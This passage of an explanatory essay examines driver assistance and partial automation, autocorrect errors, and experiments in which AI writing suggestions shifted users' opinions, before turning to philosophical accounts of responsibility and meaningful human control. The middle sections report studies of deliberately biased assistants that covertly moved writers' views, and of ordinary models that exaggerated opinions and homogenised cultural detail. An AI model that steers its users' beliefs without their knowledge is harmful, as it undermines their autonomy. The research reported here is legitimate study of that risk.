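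These percentages compare small groups. On average across the two makes of each type, about 9% of owners of noncooperative systems would have stayed hands-off beside the steady pickup, against 5.5% of owners of cooperative ones. The figures were 10% and 5% beside the weaving pickup. The estimate of 40% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 61%.

Mueller suggests that a system that switches off whenever the driver steers may discourage drivers from steering, because turning it back on is a nuisance. If so, a driver can have full authority over the wheel and still be reluctant to use it. But the owners were reacting to videos, and people who like to steer may choose different cars. The researchers adjusted for how often owners usually drove hands-free and how they would steer without assistance, but this accounts for only some of the differences between owners.

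A system that stays on isn't necessarily cooperative in practice. Mueller and colleagues note that some resist so strongly that drivers complain of having to fight them. Some carmakers have the motor resist firmly at first, then quickly give way as the driver keeps turning the wheel. Between 66% and 76% of owners in each group preferred to let the system work on its own, while 13% to 18% preferred to be involved in the steering.

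### A month with lane centring

Drivers can become less attentive as they get used to this arrangement. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes a study in which researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed ten people who drove a Volvo S90 for a month. According to the corrected figures, after a month of using the car's Pilot Assist system, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

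*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes a later study of 29 drivers that found a similar problem with the same model of car. Participants ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. A third group, which had updated lane centring and attention reminders, didn't get worse, but was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system.

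The same article describes 14 people who had never used partial automation and drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Tesla's Autopilot then measured drivers' attention only by the force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a short time, it prompted the driver to turn the wheel slightly. Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about half of them with at least one hand on the wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, but the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64% because drivers had learned to respond in time. They also looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of the reminders.

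These drivers were turning the wheel only to satisfy a sensor, not to change the car's direction. In a log of steering force, a driver would appear to be regularly taking part even if she was reading her messages between nudges. Even a driver who is holding the wheel and watching the road may not be ready to act. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* cites an experiment in which reminders got drivers to do both, yet some still failed to stop the car from hitting an object in its path.

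### Crashes and lane-departure prevention

The largest set of crash data comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, which brings together carmakers and the US road-safety regulator. The partnership's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combines equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. It compares crashes in which a single vehicle left the road with a control group of other crashes, to account for how much people drove each kind of car.

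Cars with both lane-departure warning and lane-keeping assistance, which steers the car back, had 5.3% fewer of these crashes than cars with no lane system, and 9.2% fewer crashes with moderate or worse injuries. Cars with only the warning showed no clear reduction. IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* gives an earlier estimate of 11% fewer relevant crashes for the warning. Automatic emergency braking had a much larger effect, with 49% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead.

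PARTS knew which cars had a lane system but not whether it was on, so its figures may understate the system's effect when it is on. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports that almost nine in ten American drivers keep lane warning and prevention on. It also estimates that these systems could address up to 23% of fatal crashes involving passenger vehicles. Hines's *New IAG study* (2026) reports an Australian insurer's finding that 60% of drivers disable safety systems, but that figure isn't specific to lane systems.

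Other evidence is less clear. A smaller IIHS study of Nissans and BMWs found that lane-departure prevention had no significant effect on lane-departure crashes. In IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), Mazdas with the fullest set of features had 39% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, while those with only automatic front braking had 13% fewer. The fullest set included lane-departure prevention, but the analysis couldn't isolate its effect, and the most noticeable gains came from better front braking and automatic rear braking.

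An intervention can prevent harm even when it reduces a driver's control. When a driver falls asleep and the car drifts towards the verge, a motor that steers it back takes no control from her, because she can't steer at that moment. The same motor does take some control from a driver who is awake and means to cross the line, but she can usually overcome it by turning the wheel more firmly. Software that brakes for a car cutting in before the driver has reacted also takes a little of her control, but it responds sooner than she would.

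### Crashes and partial automation

The case for partial automation as a safety feature is weaker. IIHS compared crash rates for Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. Rogues with both partial automation and lane-departure prevention had 44% fewer lane-departure crashes than those with neither, but other differences between the cars or their drivers probably explain the reduction. The apparent benefit was the same on low-speed roads, where the system offers little convenience, as on the fast roads where people are most likely to use it. The differences in crash rates were also greatest in the dark, and Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights.

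The BMWs showed no significant effect on lane-departure crashes, and insurance claims for both makes showed no significant extra benefit from partial automation. IIHS president David Harkey calls partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". The cars studied were older, and newer systems may do better.

The PARTS data include newer models. Cars with lane warning, lane-keeping and lane centring had 4.4% fewer road-departure crashes than cars with no lane system, and 10.6% fewer such crashes with moderate or worse injuries. Cars with only warning and lane-keeping had similar results, so centring may have added little. Only cars with all three features showed a significant reduction in fatal or serious crashes, estimated at 12%, with a plausible range of 1% to 21%. Not all of these cars combined lane centring with automatic speed control, so the data are an imperfect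 test of partial automation.

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examined crashes in which cars with all three features still ran off the road. These cars were overrepresented in such crashes when the driver was 65 or over, and on roads with three lanes or with five or more. The result for wide roads is surprising because many are the kind of highway carmakers design these systems for. PARTS did not establish a cause, and differences in how or where people drove might explain the association.

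Cars that do all the driving have a better record. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had a rate of police-reportable crashes 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. Passengers in these cars can't steer, but nobody relies on them to catch the software's mistakes. Partial automation relies on the driver to catch them, though she may have had nothing to correct for the past half hour. The NTSB, the US transport-safety investigator, examined two fatal 2024 crashes in which Fords in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at highway speed.

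## Do writing suggestions change what people write and think?

Like the driver of a partly automated car, someone using a spreadsheet has to catch mistakes she has little reason to expect. For years, when geneticists typed gene names into Microsoft Excel, it changed SEPT2, short for Septin 2, to "2-Sep" and MARCH1 to "1-Mar". Excel showed no message when it did this, so these changes are silent modifications. They came from a rule that turns anything resembling a date into one, not from AI.

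### Genes that turned into dates

Researchers first reported in 2004 that Excel was converting gene names into dates or numbers. In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016) searched the Excel files attached to papers in 18 journals. Of the 3,597 papers from 2005 to 2015 that included lists of genes, 704 (19.6%) had at least one converted name. Some of the errors were in the first few lines of a file, where anyone who opened it could have seen them. In 166 of the 987 affected files, nothing else identified the genes, so readers could not work out which ones the researchers had meant.

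Publicity made little difference. *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) examined 11,117 papers with Excel gene lists from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 of them (30.9%). The share was 30.1% in 2014 and 31.4% in 2020. The overall figure is higher than in the earlier search partly because this one covered far more journals and also counted gene names that had become five-digit numbers. Excel stores a date as the number of days since the start of 1900, so someone who entered SEPT2 in 2016, saw "2-Sep" and changed the cell's format to text would get 42615 instead of the gene name.

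Most people who type something like a date into a spreadsheet probably mean a date. But a rule that suits most users can fail a minority almost every time, as with the keyboard that replaces "ill" with "I'll". The committee that names human genes eventually adapted to the software, changing SEPT1 to SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 to MARCHF1.

Microsoft's setting for turning off the conversion became widely available only in October 2023, according to MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up* (2023). Excel still converts by default, and Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions* warns that an entry with a hyphen, such as JAN-1, may become a date even with the conversion off. Excel now also has an optional warning, but according to Fifadra's *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*, it appears only when someone opens a .csv or similar text file.

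These studies counted papers with at least one error, so their counts don't show how many papers reached wrong conclusions. Abeysooriya and colleagues mention an argument that the errors hardly affect a paper's findings, but they see the errors as a sign of how easily mistakes go unnoticed in large spreadsheets.

Readers can recognise a gene name that has been converted to a date, because no gene is called 2-Sep, but they can't tell from a sentence whether its writer saw a suggestion first. Researchers therefore have to compare what people write with and without suggestions to find out what effect they have.

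### Shorter captions, vaguer recipes

In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (2020), Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos asked 109 people to write captions for 12 photographs on a touchscreen keyboard. For some captions, a bar above the keys always showed the three most likely next words. For others, it showed them only when the software's confidence was fairly high, and for the rest the bar was hidden. The researchers called a word predictable if the software would have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter. They applied this test to all the captions, including those written with the bar hidden, so they could compare the texts regardless of how people had entered them.

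Captions contained an average of 5.6 unpredictable words when the bar was always visible and 6.7 when it was hidden. With the bar, people might write "man", for example, where they would otherwise have written "hitter" or "baseball player". Captions were also slightly shorter with the bar. The researchers suspect that suggestions lead people to skip words. Someone about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis" in the bar, tap it and leave out the colour. In 69% of the captions written without suggestions, the bar would have offered at least one shortcut of this kind.

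The participants had been promised a bonus for the most specific and accurate captions, so leaving out detail could lose them money. But they left fewer typing errors when they had suggestions, and they found the task less demanding. They overwhelmingly chose a keyboard with suggestions when asked which had helped most with accuracy, specificity and speed. The software was trained on captions of similar photographs, and the researchers don't claim that commercial keyboards affect writing to the same degree. In a dissertation, Arnold (2020) found that suggesting whole phrases made writing even more predictable than suggesting single words, and that phrases with a positive slant led people to write more positively.

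The software's predictions depend on the text it has learned from. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote short texts in English about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some of them, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The researchers did not instruct it to favour any culture, but the first food it suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

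With suggestions, about 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans' came from the model. Both groups finished roughly a third faster, and the two groups' writing became more alike. The researchers trained a classifier to tell which country a text came from. It correctly identified 90.6% of the texts written without suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them. On the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always answering "Indian" would have been almost as accurate for the emails written with suggestions, since 55% of the people who had suggestions were Indian.

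With suggestions, Indians' writing moved 0.22 standard deviations closer to Americans' unaided writing, while Americans' writing moved only 0.12 closer to Indians' unaided writing. Both shifts are small, and they are less certain than the statistical tests indicate, because the tests treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent when each text appeared in many pairs and all the texts came from only 118 people. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence, because errors fell by about the same amount in both groups.

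One Indian writer without suggestions described making chicken biryani in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and serving it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. Another, who had suggestions, praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices". The researchers chose these examples to illustrate their point. They found little sign that people had switched subjects. Three of the 24 Indians without suggestions wrote about Christmas, as did five of the 36 with them, almost the same share. Sushi appeared in three essays written with suggestions and in none written without. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that suggestions changed how people described their favourite things than that they changed which ones people chose.

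### Who feels like the author?

The same paper cites earlier research in which suggestions reduced people's sense of owning what they had written. In one such experiment, by Kadoma and colleagues, participants wrote imaginary requests for promotion with an AI assistant. Those who accepted more suggestions tended to feel less in control, but the effect was smaller among people who felt included by the assistant.

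In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just used an opinionated assistant, one whose suggestions favour one side of an issue, to write a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers replayed each writing session and asked the writer what they had been thinking when a suggestion appeared. Writers had often started reading suggestions before working out what they wanted to say, and then developed the ideas they had read. They still felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

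The writers had fairly good reason to feel in control, since any of them could have deleted any sentence. But deleting a suggested idea doesn't give a writer the idea she might have had with a few more seconds to think.

People may even prefer AI-written text after writing their own. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs giving their opinions on three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph on each proposal, based on the participant's numerical rating, notes or finished paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then to choose between it and their own.

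Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, usually very lightly. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better. They had already written their own paragraphs, so they were not choosing the AI version just to save effort.

More than 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. On scales from 0 to 100, they judged the AI versions 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer, but thought the writers sounded 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. Hesitant writers sounded 18.3 points more confident with AI, while writers who already sounded sure barely changed, so people sounded more alike. These effects on readers' impressions were on average about half as large when the AI worked from the writer's whole paragraph.

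Röttger and colleagues call these differences distortions, which assumes that a person's own paragraph represents her more accurately. That isn't always true, because someone who writes hesitantly may hold a firm opinion that the AI conveys better than she can. But most of the writers said they did not want AI to make their opinions seem more extreme, and then approved paragraphs that did.

They may not have noticed, or they may have accepted it for the sake of clearer prose. To find out, the researchers showed another 669 writers messages about how AI tends to change writing, such as by making opinions seem more extreme. Writers had to acknowledge the message before editing and again before choosing. The messages had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI paragraph or preferred it. This suggests that ignorance of the general tendency was not the main reason, though a writer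 who knows that AI exaggerates can still miss where it has exaggerated her own opinions.

The researchers also tried to make the AI exaggerate less. Instructing it to preserve the writer's position did not significantly help. Using separate models to steer it towards less distorting text reduced the exaggeration, but writers then accepted its paragraphs less readily. In further tests, readers trusted AI-assisted writers more than unassisted ones, and AI-written text persuaded them more the more it distorted. Writers who want to win an argument therefore have some reason to keep the exaggeration.

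### An assistant with an opinion

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether writing with an opinionated assistant changes what people think as well as what they write. In the study, 1,506 Americans replied to a mock online discussion about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which argued either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

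When a writer paused for about a second and a half, a suggestion appeared letter by letter, and she could accept it one word at a time. The researchers gave the model a hidden instruction about which side to take. They had to repeat it just before the writer's latest sentence, because otherwise the suggestions tended to match her opinion once she had argued strongly for it.

A separate group of 500 people judged which side each of the 9,223 sentences took. People writing unaided argued in 28% of their sentences that social media is good and in 38% that it is bad. People writing with an opinionated assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for the assistant's side, whichever side that was.

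In a survey afterwards, 35% of the unaided writers said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant's suggestions supported that view. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations when the suggestions were favorable to social media and by 0.19 in the opposite direction when they were critical. A shift of that size would move someone from the median opinion to about the 58th percentile. This is a small change for one person, but participants spent an average of six minutes on the whole study.

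Few people noticed that the assistant's suggestions were slanted. Among those whose opinion matched the assistant's, 10% thought the suggestions were unbalanced. Among those who disagreed with it, 30% did, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Similarly, players in the virtual-reality finger game noticed far more of the changes that hindered them than of those that helped.

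The researchers did not ask participants for their opinions before the writing task because they worried that people would feel bound by their answers. Random assignment still let them compare the groups' averages, but they could not measure how far any individual had moved. At the end, they asked participants what they had thought beforehand, and even these answers differed slightly depending on which assistant people had used.

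### Half a point on a five-point scale

Two later experiments, with 2,582 participants, filled this gap. Williams-Ceci and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the 2023 study, published them in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They had registered their plans for both before collecting data. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the experiments worked.

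In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing. One group wrote unaided. Another received suggestions of about 24 words at a time from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before starting and then wrote without suggestions. Afterwards, everyone answered a survey that hid the question about testing among unrelated ones.

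On a five-point scale, people who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote unaided. The average would move about that much if half of them shifted one step, say from "not sure" towards yes, and the rest stayed where they were. The suggestions had a stronger effect than the list of arguments. Roughly 30% of the people who received suggestions accepted none of them, and their attitudes shifted too.

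For the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant now ran on GPT-4, and its suggestions leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example in which a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant completed the sentence with the view that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

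Participants who received suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the assistant's side, while those without suggestions did not. Recent news or a chance difference between the groups is therefore unlikely to explain the result. About three quarters of the recipients called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Dolan reports that most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

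The researchers expected people to resist the influence if they knew about the bias. They warned some participants before the writing task and told others immediately after it, but neither approach reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American for its article *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

The experiment spread 1,097 people over several groups and four topics, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the warnings. Still, the result suggests that the general disclaimers AI companies often put on their products may not work, and it agrees with what Röttger and colleagues found for their own messages. A warning tells the writer that the assistant is biased, but to correct for its influence she would need to know what she would have written without it. A warning shown after the essay also reaches her only once she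 has written it. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work better next to each biased suggestion.

### Why do opinions move?

Convenience probably explains some, but not all, of the effect of suggestions on what people write. Paid participants want to finish, and accepting a sentence is quicker than thinking of one. In the social media experiment, the opinionated assistants shifted the average post by 0.29 on a scale from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good). The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in less than 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took between four and six minutes. People in the slower group were probably not just trying to finish, since they spent about five minutes on five sentences. But people chose their own pace, so the fast and slow writers may have differed in other ways.

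Participants in that experiment also wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. More importantly, convenience can't explain why people gave different answers in a survey afterwards, when there was no assistant to save them work, or why attitudes shifted among people who had accepted no suggestions.

That last finding is hard to interpret because people chose whether to accept suggestions. In the social media experiment, those who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer. If the same was true for standardised testing, the people who accepted nothing were probably more opposed to testing than average at the start, and comparing them with all the unaided writers would understate how far their views shifted. But they may instead have already favoured testing and had plenty to say about it, in which case their views might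 not have shifted at all.

The assistant may also have persuaded people by giving them arguments they hadn't thought of. The list of arguments tested this, and it had less effect than the suggestions, so new information can't be the whole explanation. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper, reaches the same conclusion. But people read the list all at once, before they began writing, and may have skimmed it, whereas the suggestions came one at a time, just when the writer was looking for something to say, and fitted the sentence she was working on. The experiment shows that the way people encounter an argument matters, but it doesn't show which of these differences was responsible.

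Jakesch and colleagues give another reason to doubt that arguments were the main influence. Their participants leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas people persuaded by arguments should change their minds gradually. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with the list, because one good argument in the first suggestion might have been enough to persuade them.

People may also persuade themselves by writing. Someone who has just written that testing is fair may adjust her opinion to match, because the inconsistency bothers her. Or she may treat her essay as evidence of what she thinks, especially if she had no firm view before. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the shift had something to do with people writing in a more biased way, but she based this on earlier psychological research, not on a test in these experiments.

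This explanation could also apply to the people who accepted no suggestions, because they could still have written more one-sided essays in their own words. Bhat and colleagues found some support for this in the logs of 1,291 writing sessions. The finished text was more likely to include a topic if suggestions had raised it, even after they accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. But the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already typed, so part of this link may exist because it suggested topics that writers were already going to cover.

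The suggestions may also have changed which arguments came to mind. After several minutes of reading about the benefits of testing, a person can recall those benefits more easily than the drawbacks when answering the survey. This would explain why people's opinions shifted even when they accepted no suggestions, and it fits the interviews where writers described reading suggestions before finishing their own thoughts. If this is the only cause, the effect should fade as other arguments come back to mind, whereas an opinion that someone has revised to match their own essay might last longer.

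Respect for the assistant could also have contributed. Even among people who disagreed with it about social media, only 15% said it lacked knowledge or expertise. But their comments suggested they didn't feel obliged to go along with it.

Williams-Ceci acknowledges that her team did not design the experiments to identify the mechanism. One way to test self-persuasion would be to have some participants watch the suggestions appear in another person's essay, so that they see the same arguments at the same pace but write nothing themselves. If their opinions shifted as much as the writers' did, the act of writing would explain little of the shift.

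### From biased assistants to ordinary ones

In all the experiments that measured a change in opinion, the researchers had deliberately made the assistant biased. Jakesch and colleagues did so to find out what such systems could do, including when used by someone who wanted to sway people. Their results don't measure how far an ordinary assistant moves its users. GPT-3 needed repeated instructions to keep arguing against a determined writer, which suggests that an ordinary assistant may often reinforce the opinion a person has already begun to express. That would be consistent with Röttger and colleagues' finding that ordinary assistants make writers seem more extreme.

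But a model without instructions isn't neutral either, as the Indian writers found when it suggested Christmas. On political questions, such a model might influence a writer most when she has typed only a few words and hasn't yet shown which side she is on. The opinion experiments didn't include an uninstructed assistant for comparison, so the size of that influence is unknown. They also used models that are now several generations old, and newer ones may write suggestions that are more persuasive, more balanced, or both.

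The participants were mostly paid volunteers on online platforms, writing about a topic someone else had chosen. Jakesch and colleagues chose social media as the topic partly because few people have entrenched views on it. Later experiments showed that opinions also shift on more divisive topics such as the death penalty. Still, a person who cares deeply about an issue, such as someone writing to her representative about a planned fracking site near her home, has probably thought about it more than the average participant and may be harder to influence.

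Probably little of the shift came from participants guessing what the researchers were looking for and trying to oblige. Only about 14% of participants in the social media experiment suggested that it might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. In the second of the later experiments, weeks passed between the first survey and the essay. The people who were warned in that experiment had the most reason to suspect its purpose, but they shifted as much as the others.

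The same researchers did much of this work, so the agreement between the 2023 and 2026 results is less reassuring than a replication by another laboratory would be. Röttger and colleagues provide independent evidence that people readily endorse AI text that changes how they come across, but did not test whether the writers' own opinions changed.

It also isn't clear how long the effect lasts. The surveys came soon after the writing, and someone who uses the same assistant every day might drift further with each essay or return to her old opinion in between. Naaman warned, in Science News, that a biased assistant could decide an election because "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". The shift would have to last until election day and be strong enough to change how people vote, and a half-point change in someone's view of fracking may not do either. But a bias in a product that millions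 of people use pushes them all the same way, so it would not cancel out as the influence of many talkative friends might.

Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help, so that he knows the original idea is his. This seems sensible, because a suggestion can't interrupt a thought that is already written down. But writers who do this may still end up with text that isn't in their own words. In a study by Röttger and colleagues, all the participants wrote their own paragraph before they saw the AI's, and they still usually chose the AI's.

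## What would make the person the one who decides?

A writer who prefers the machine's paragraph to her own has made a choice, and so has a driver who lets the lane assistant steer through a bend. Whether either of them decided the outcome depends on what deciding requires. Philosophers have mostly studied the related question of when a person is morally responsible for an action. They have proposed several conditions, and a person sharing control with a machine often meets one but not another.

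The simplest condition is difference-making, which means the outcome would have been different if the person had wanted something else. This is close to the definition of effective control, and it seems so obvious that for a long time hardly anyone questioned it.

### A device that never has to step in

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argues against the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. In his best-known example, Black wants Jones to do something and waits until Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to choose what Black wants, Black does nothing. Otherwise, Black forces the choice with a threat, a potion or direct interference with Jones's brain. Jones chooses the action for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems exactly as responsible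 as he would have been without Black.

Frankfurt notes that a programmed machine could replace Black. In *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, Fischer (1999) imagines such a machine in a voter's brain. It would make the voter choose Gore if he were about to choose Bush, but he chooses Gore on his own.

Some assistants work like Black in Frankfurt's example. When a *Lunar Lander* player fired a suitable thruster, Reddy and colleagues' software let the command through, and the spacecraft did what it would have done without the software. By Frankfurt's reasoning, a landing made entirely of such commands is the player's own, even if the software would never have let her crash. A keyboard that leaves "the" alone but would have corrected "teh" works the same way.

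But the comparison is imperfect. Black is "an excellent judge of such things" and predicts Jones's choice without error, perhaps from a twitch in his face. Software that infers a goal from the first push of a joystick is much less accurate, so it sometimes replaces a command that was right. Black also changes what Jones decides, whereas the software usually changes only what happens afterwards. A player whom the software overrules still wants the other thruster to fire and may notice that it didn't. Finally, the argument applies only while the device stays idle, and a system that averages the user's command with its own affects every movement on which the two differ.

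Frankfurt's argument is about responsibility, not who settles the outcome. He says of Jones, "What action he performs is not up to him." Suppose every voter had Fischer's device, which would make her vote for Gore if she were about to choose someone else. Each person who chose Gore unaided might be responsible for her vote, but the voters would not have decided the election. Similarly, a user may deserve credit for steering the arm to the cup without having been able to affect whether it went there. Deciding an outcome can therefore require making a difference to it, even if responsibility doesn't.

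Some philosophers reply that people in Frankfurt's examples do have an alternative, because they could at least have failed to act of their own accord. Fischer discusses an example from Keith Wyma, who learned to ride a bicycle with his father running beside him, hands resting lightly on him. Wyma could not have fallen, because his father would have steadied him. Wyma thinks the ride was his own because he could have wobbled enough to need that help and didn't, but Fischer answers that it was his because of how he pedalled and balanced.

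Fischer seems right about what made the ride Wyma's. But the chance to falter matters for another reason. If Wyma had faltered, he would have felt his father's grip tighten and known he couldn't yet ride alone. A child on a bicycle that secretly balanced itself would not find this out.

In place of the old principle, Frankfurt proposes that a person is not responsible for an action if he did it only because he could not have done otherwise. This distinguishes between two users whose arm could only have gone to the cup. One wanted the cup and steered towards it, so she did what she wanted to do. The other wanted the canteen and gave up after pushing against the arm for a while.

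### The car that can only turn right

Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, imagines driving a car with a hidden fault. He wants to turn right, turns the wheel, and the car goes right in the normal way. If he had tried to go anywhere else, the car would still have gone right. The example also works if the fault is replaced by a driving instructor with a second set of controls, who would have used them to make the car go right. Fischer says the driver has guidance control, because he guides the car in the ordinary way, but lacks regulative control, the power to guide it somewhere else. Effective control is a form of regulative control. Fischer and his co-author Mark Ravizza argue that responsibility requires only guidance control.

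A person has guidance control of an action when the process that leads to it, such as ordinary deliberation, is her own and is "moderately reasons-responsive". This means that, with the same process at work, she would recognise reasons in a reasonably coherent pattern, and there is some situation in which she would act on a good reason to do otherwise. A driver who would move over for a cyclist or a horse passes this test even if she is too impatient to do so today, while someone acting under hypnosis probably fails it.

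The mechanism must also be the person's own. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain that this requires her to take responsibility for it. She must see, on suitable evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for the effects. For example, someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't shift the blame for the result to the coin.

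For results outside the body, Fischer also requires that a different movement would have led to a different result, ignoring any backup that stayed idle. When a robot arm's assistance weight (α) is 1, the machine does all the steering, so it is not an idle backup, and the user lacks guidance control of the direction however carefully she pushes. At α = 0.5 she has some guidance control, because a different push sends the arm a different way.

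Guidance control handles autocorrection less well. Suppose a woman types "ill", the keyboard silently changes it to "I'll", and she sends the message. Her typing came from ordinary deliberation, and if she had typed "unwell" instead, "I'll" would not have appeared. She seems to meet Fischer's conditions for a word she never meant to write. Fischer can reply that guidance control covers only the freedom that responsibility requires, and that responsibility also requires knowledge. That is fair, but it means that when a system silently changes what someone does, the knowledge requirement mostly determines whether she is responsible. If the keyboard counts as part of the mechanism, she may also fail the ownership condition, since she can hardly take responsibility for a process she doesn't know about.

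Fischer's account of failures to act is more helpful. In one of his examples, John sees a child struggling in the sea and can't be bothered to help. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer holds that John may be responsible for not trying to save the child but not for failing to save it. A driver who sits back while a motor she can't overpower steers towards a motorcyclist is in much the same position. She may be to blame for not resisting, but resisting would have changed nothing.

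Todd and Tognazzini (2008), who accept much of the theory's approach, argue in *A Problem for Guidance Control* that a person could meet all its conditions and still, intuitively, not be responsible.

### Human control, but by which human?

Meaningful human control began as a demand by campaigners in the debate over autonomous weapons, who wanted people, not computers, to remain in control of attacks and morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned the phrase into a theory by extending guidance control to machines, which they treat as part of the process through which people act. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

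The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, so its behaviour must change if those reasons change. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do. The same person must also be able to see that others may hold her to account for the system's effects.

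Good results don't prove that a system tracks the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that was trained to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It learned to detect snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A robot arm that infers the user's goal from distance alone has the same defect, even when it fetches the right object.

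However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of designers, programmers or legislators instead of the user's. They expect an automated car to follow society's traffic rules, but possibly not a driver's idiosyncratic interpretation of them. A car that prevented its driver from ever crossing a solid line could therefore be under meaningful human control even if the driver had almost no control over it. The theory helps establish whether people control a machine, but to judge whether a particular driver decides, we have to specify that her reasons are the ones that count.

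Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, try to make the theory usable by engineers and, in doing so, pay more attention to the individual user. They propose four properties:

- The system has an explicit domain of morally loaded situations in which it ought to operate, and the machine stays within it.
- People and the machine have compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities.
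- A person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect the machine's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

Many of the Tesla owners in the IIHS survey lacked the second property, because they believed their car would keep steering when it would have stopped steering. Nominal control most clearly violates the third. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that final authority is not enough without the ability to use it. A driver entitled to take over may no longer know what is happening on the road, and a manager may sign off an AI's hiring recommendations without assessing the candidates. The log of the woman's "successful grasp" falls short of the fourth property because it omits the machine's part and everyone who designed the machine.

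Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call shared control a promising way to balance ability and authority, because the person and the machine keep acting together. The drivers in the Delft simulator reacted faster under shared control, which gives this some support. But involvement helps only if the person can tell what the machine is contributing. The students steering a dot across a screen were also continually involved, and almost none of them noticed the computer's interference.

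Wood (2026) objects that the tracking condition is too demanding. In his example, he has set his office thermostat to 72°F and is about to meet a colleague who may fall ill if the room is too cold. Wood has a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat can't respond to it. If he forgets to change the setting, he still has control of the thermostat but has used it badly.

This is a good objection to requiring every device to respond to moral reasons, but it is less of a problem for shared autonomy. Unlike a thermostat, a shared-autonomy system can guess what its user wants and then overrule the user's input. When it does, whether it responds to the right reasons is an important part of whether the user has control.

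### Approving of a wish, and where it came from

The conditions so far mostly take the person's intention as given, but a writer might control every word and still be carrying out an idea she got from the software.

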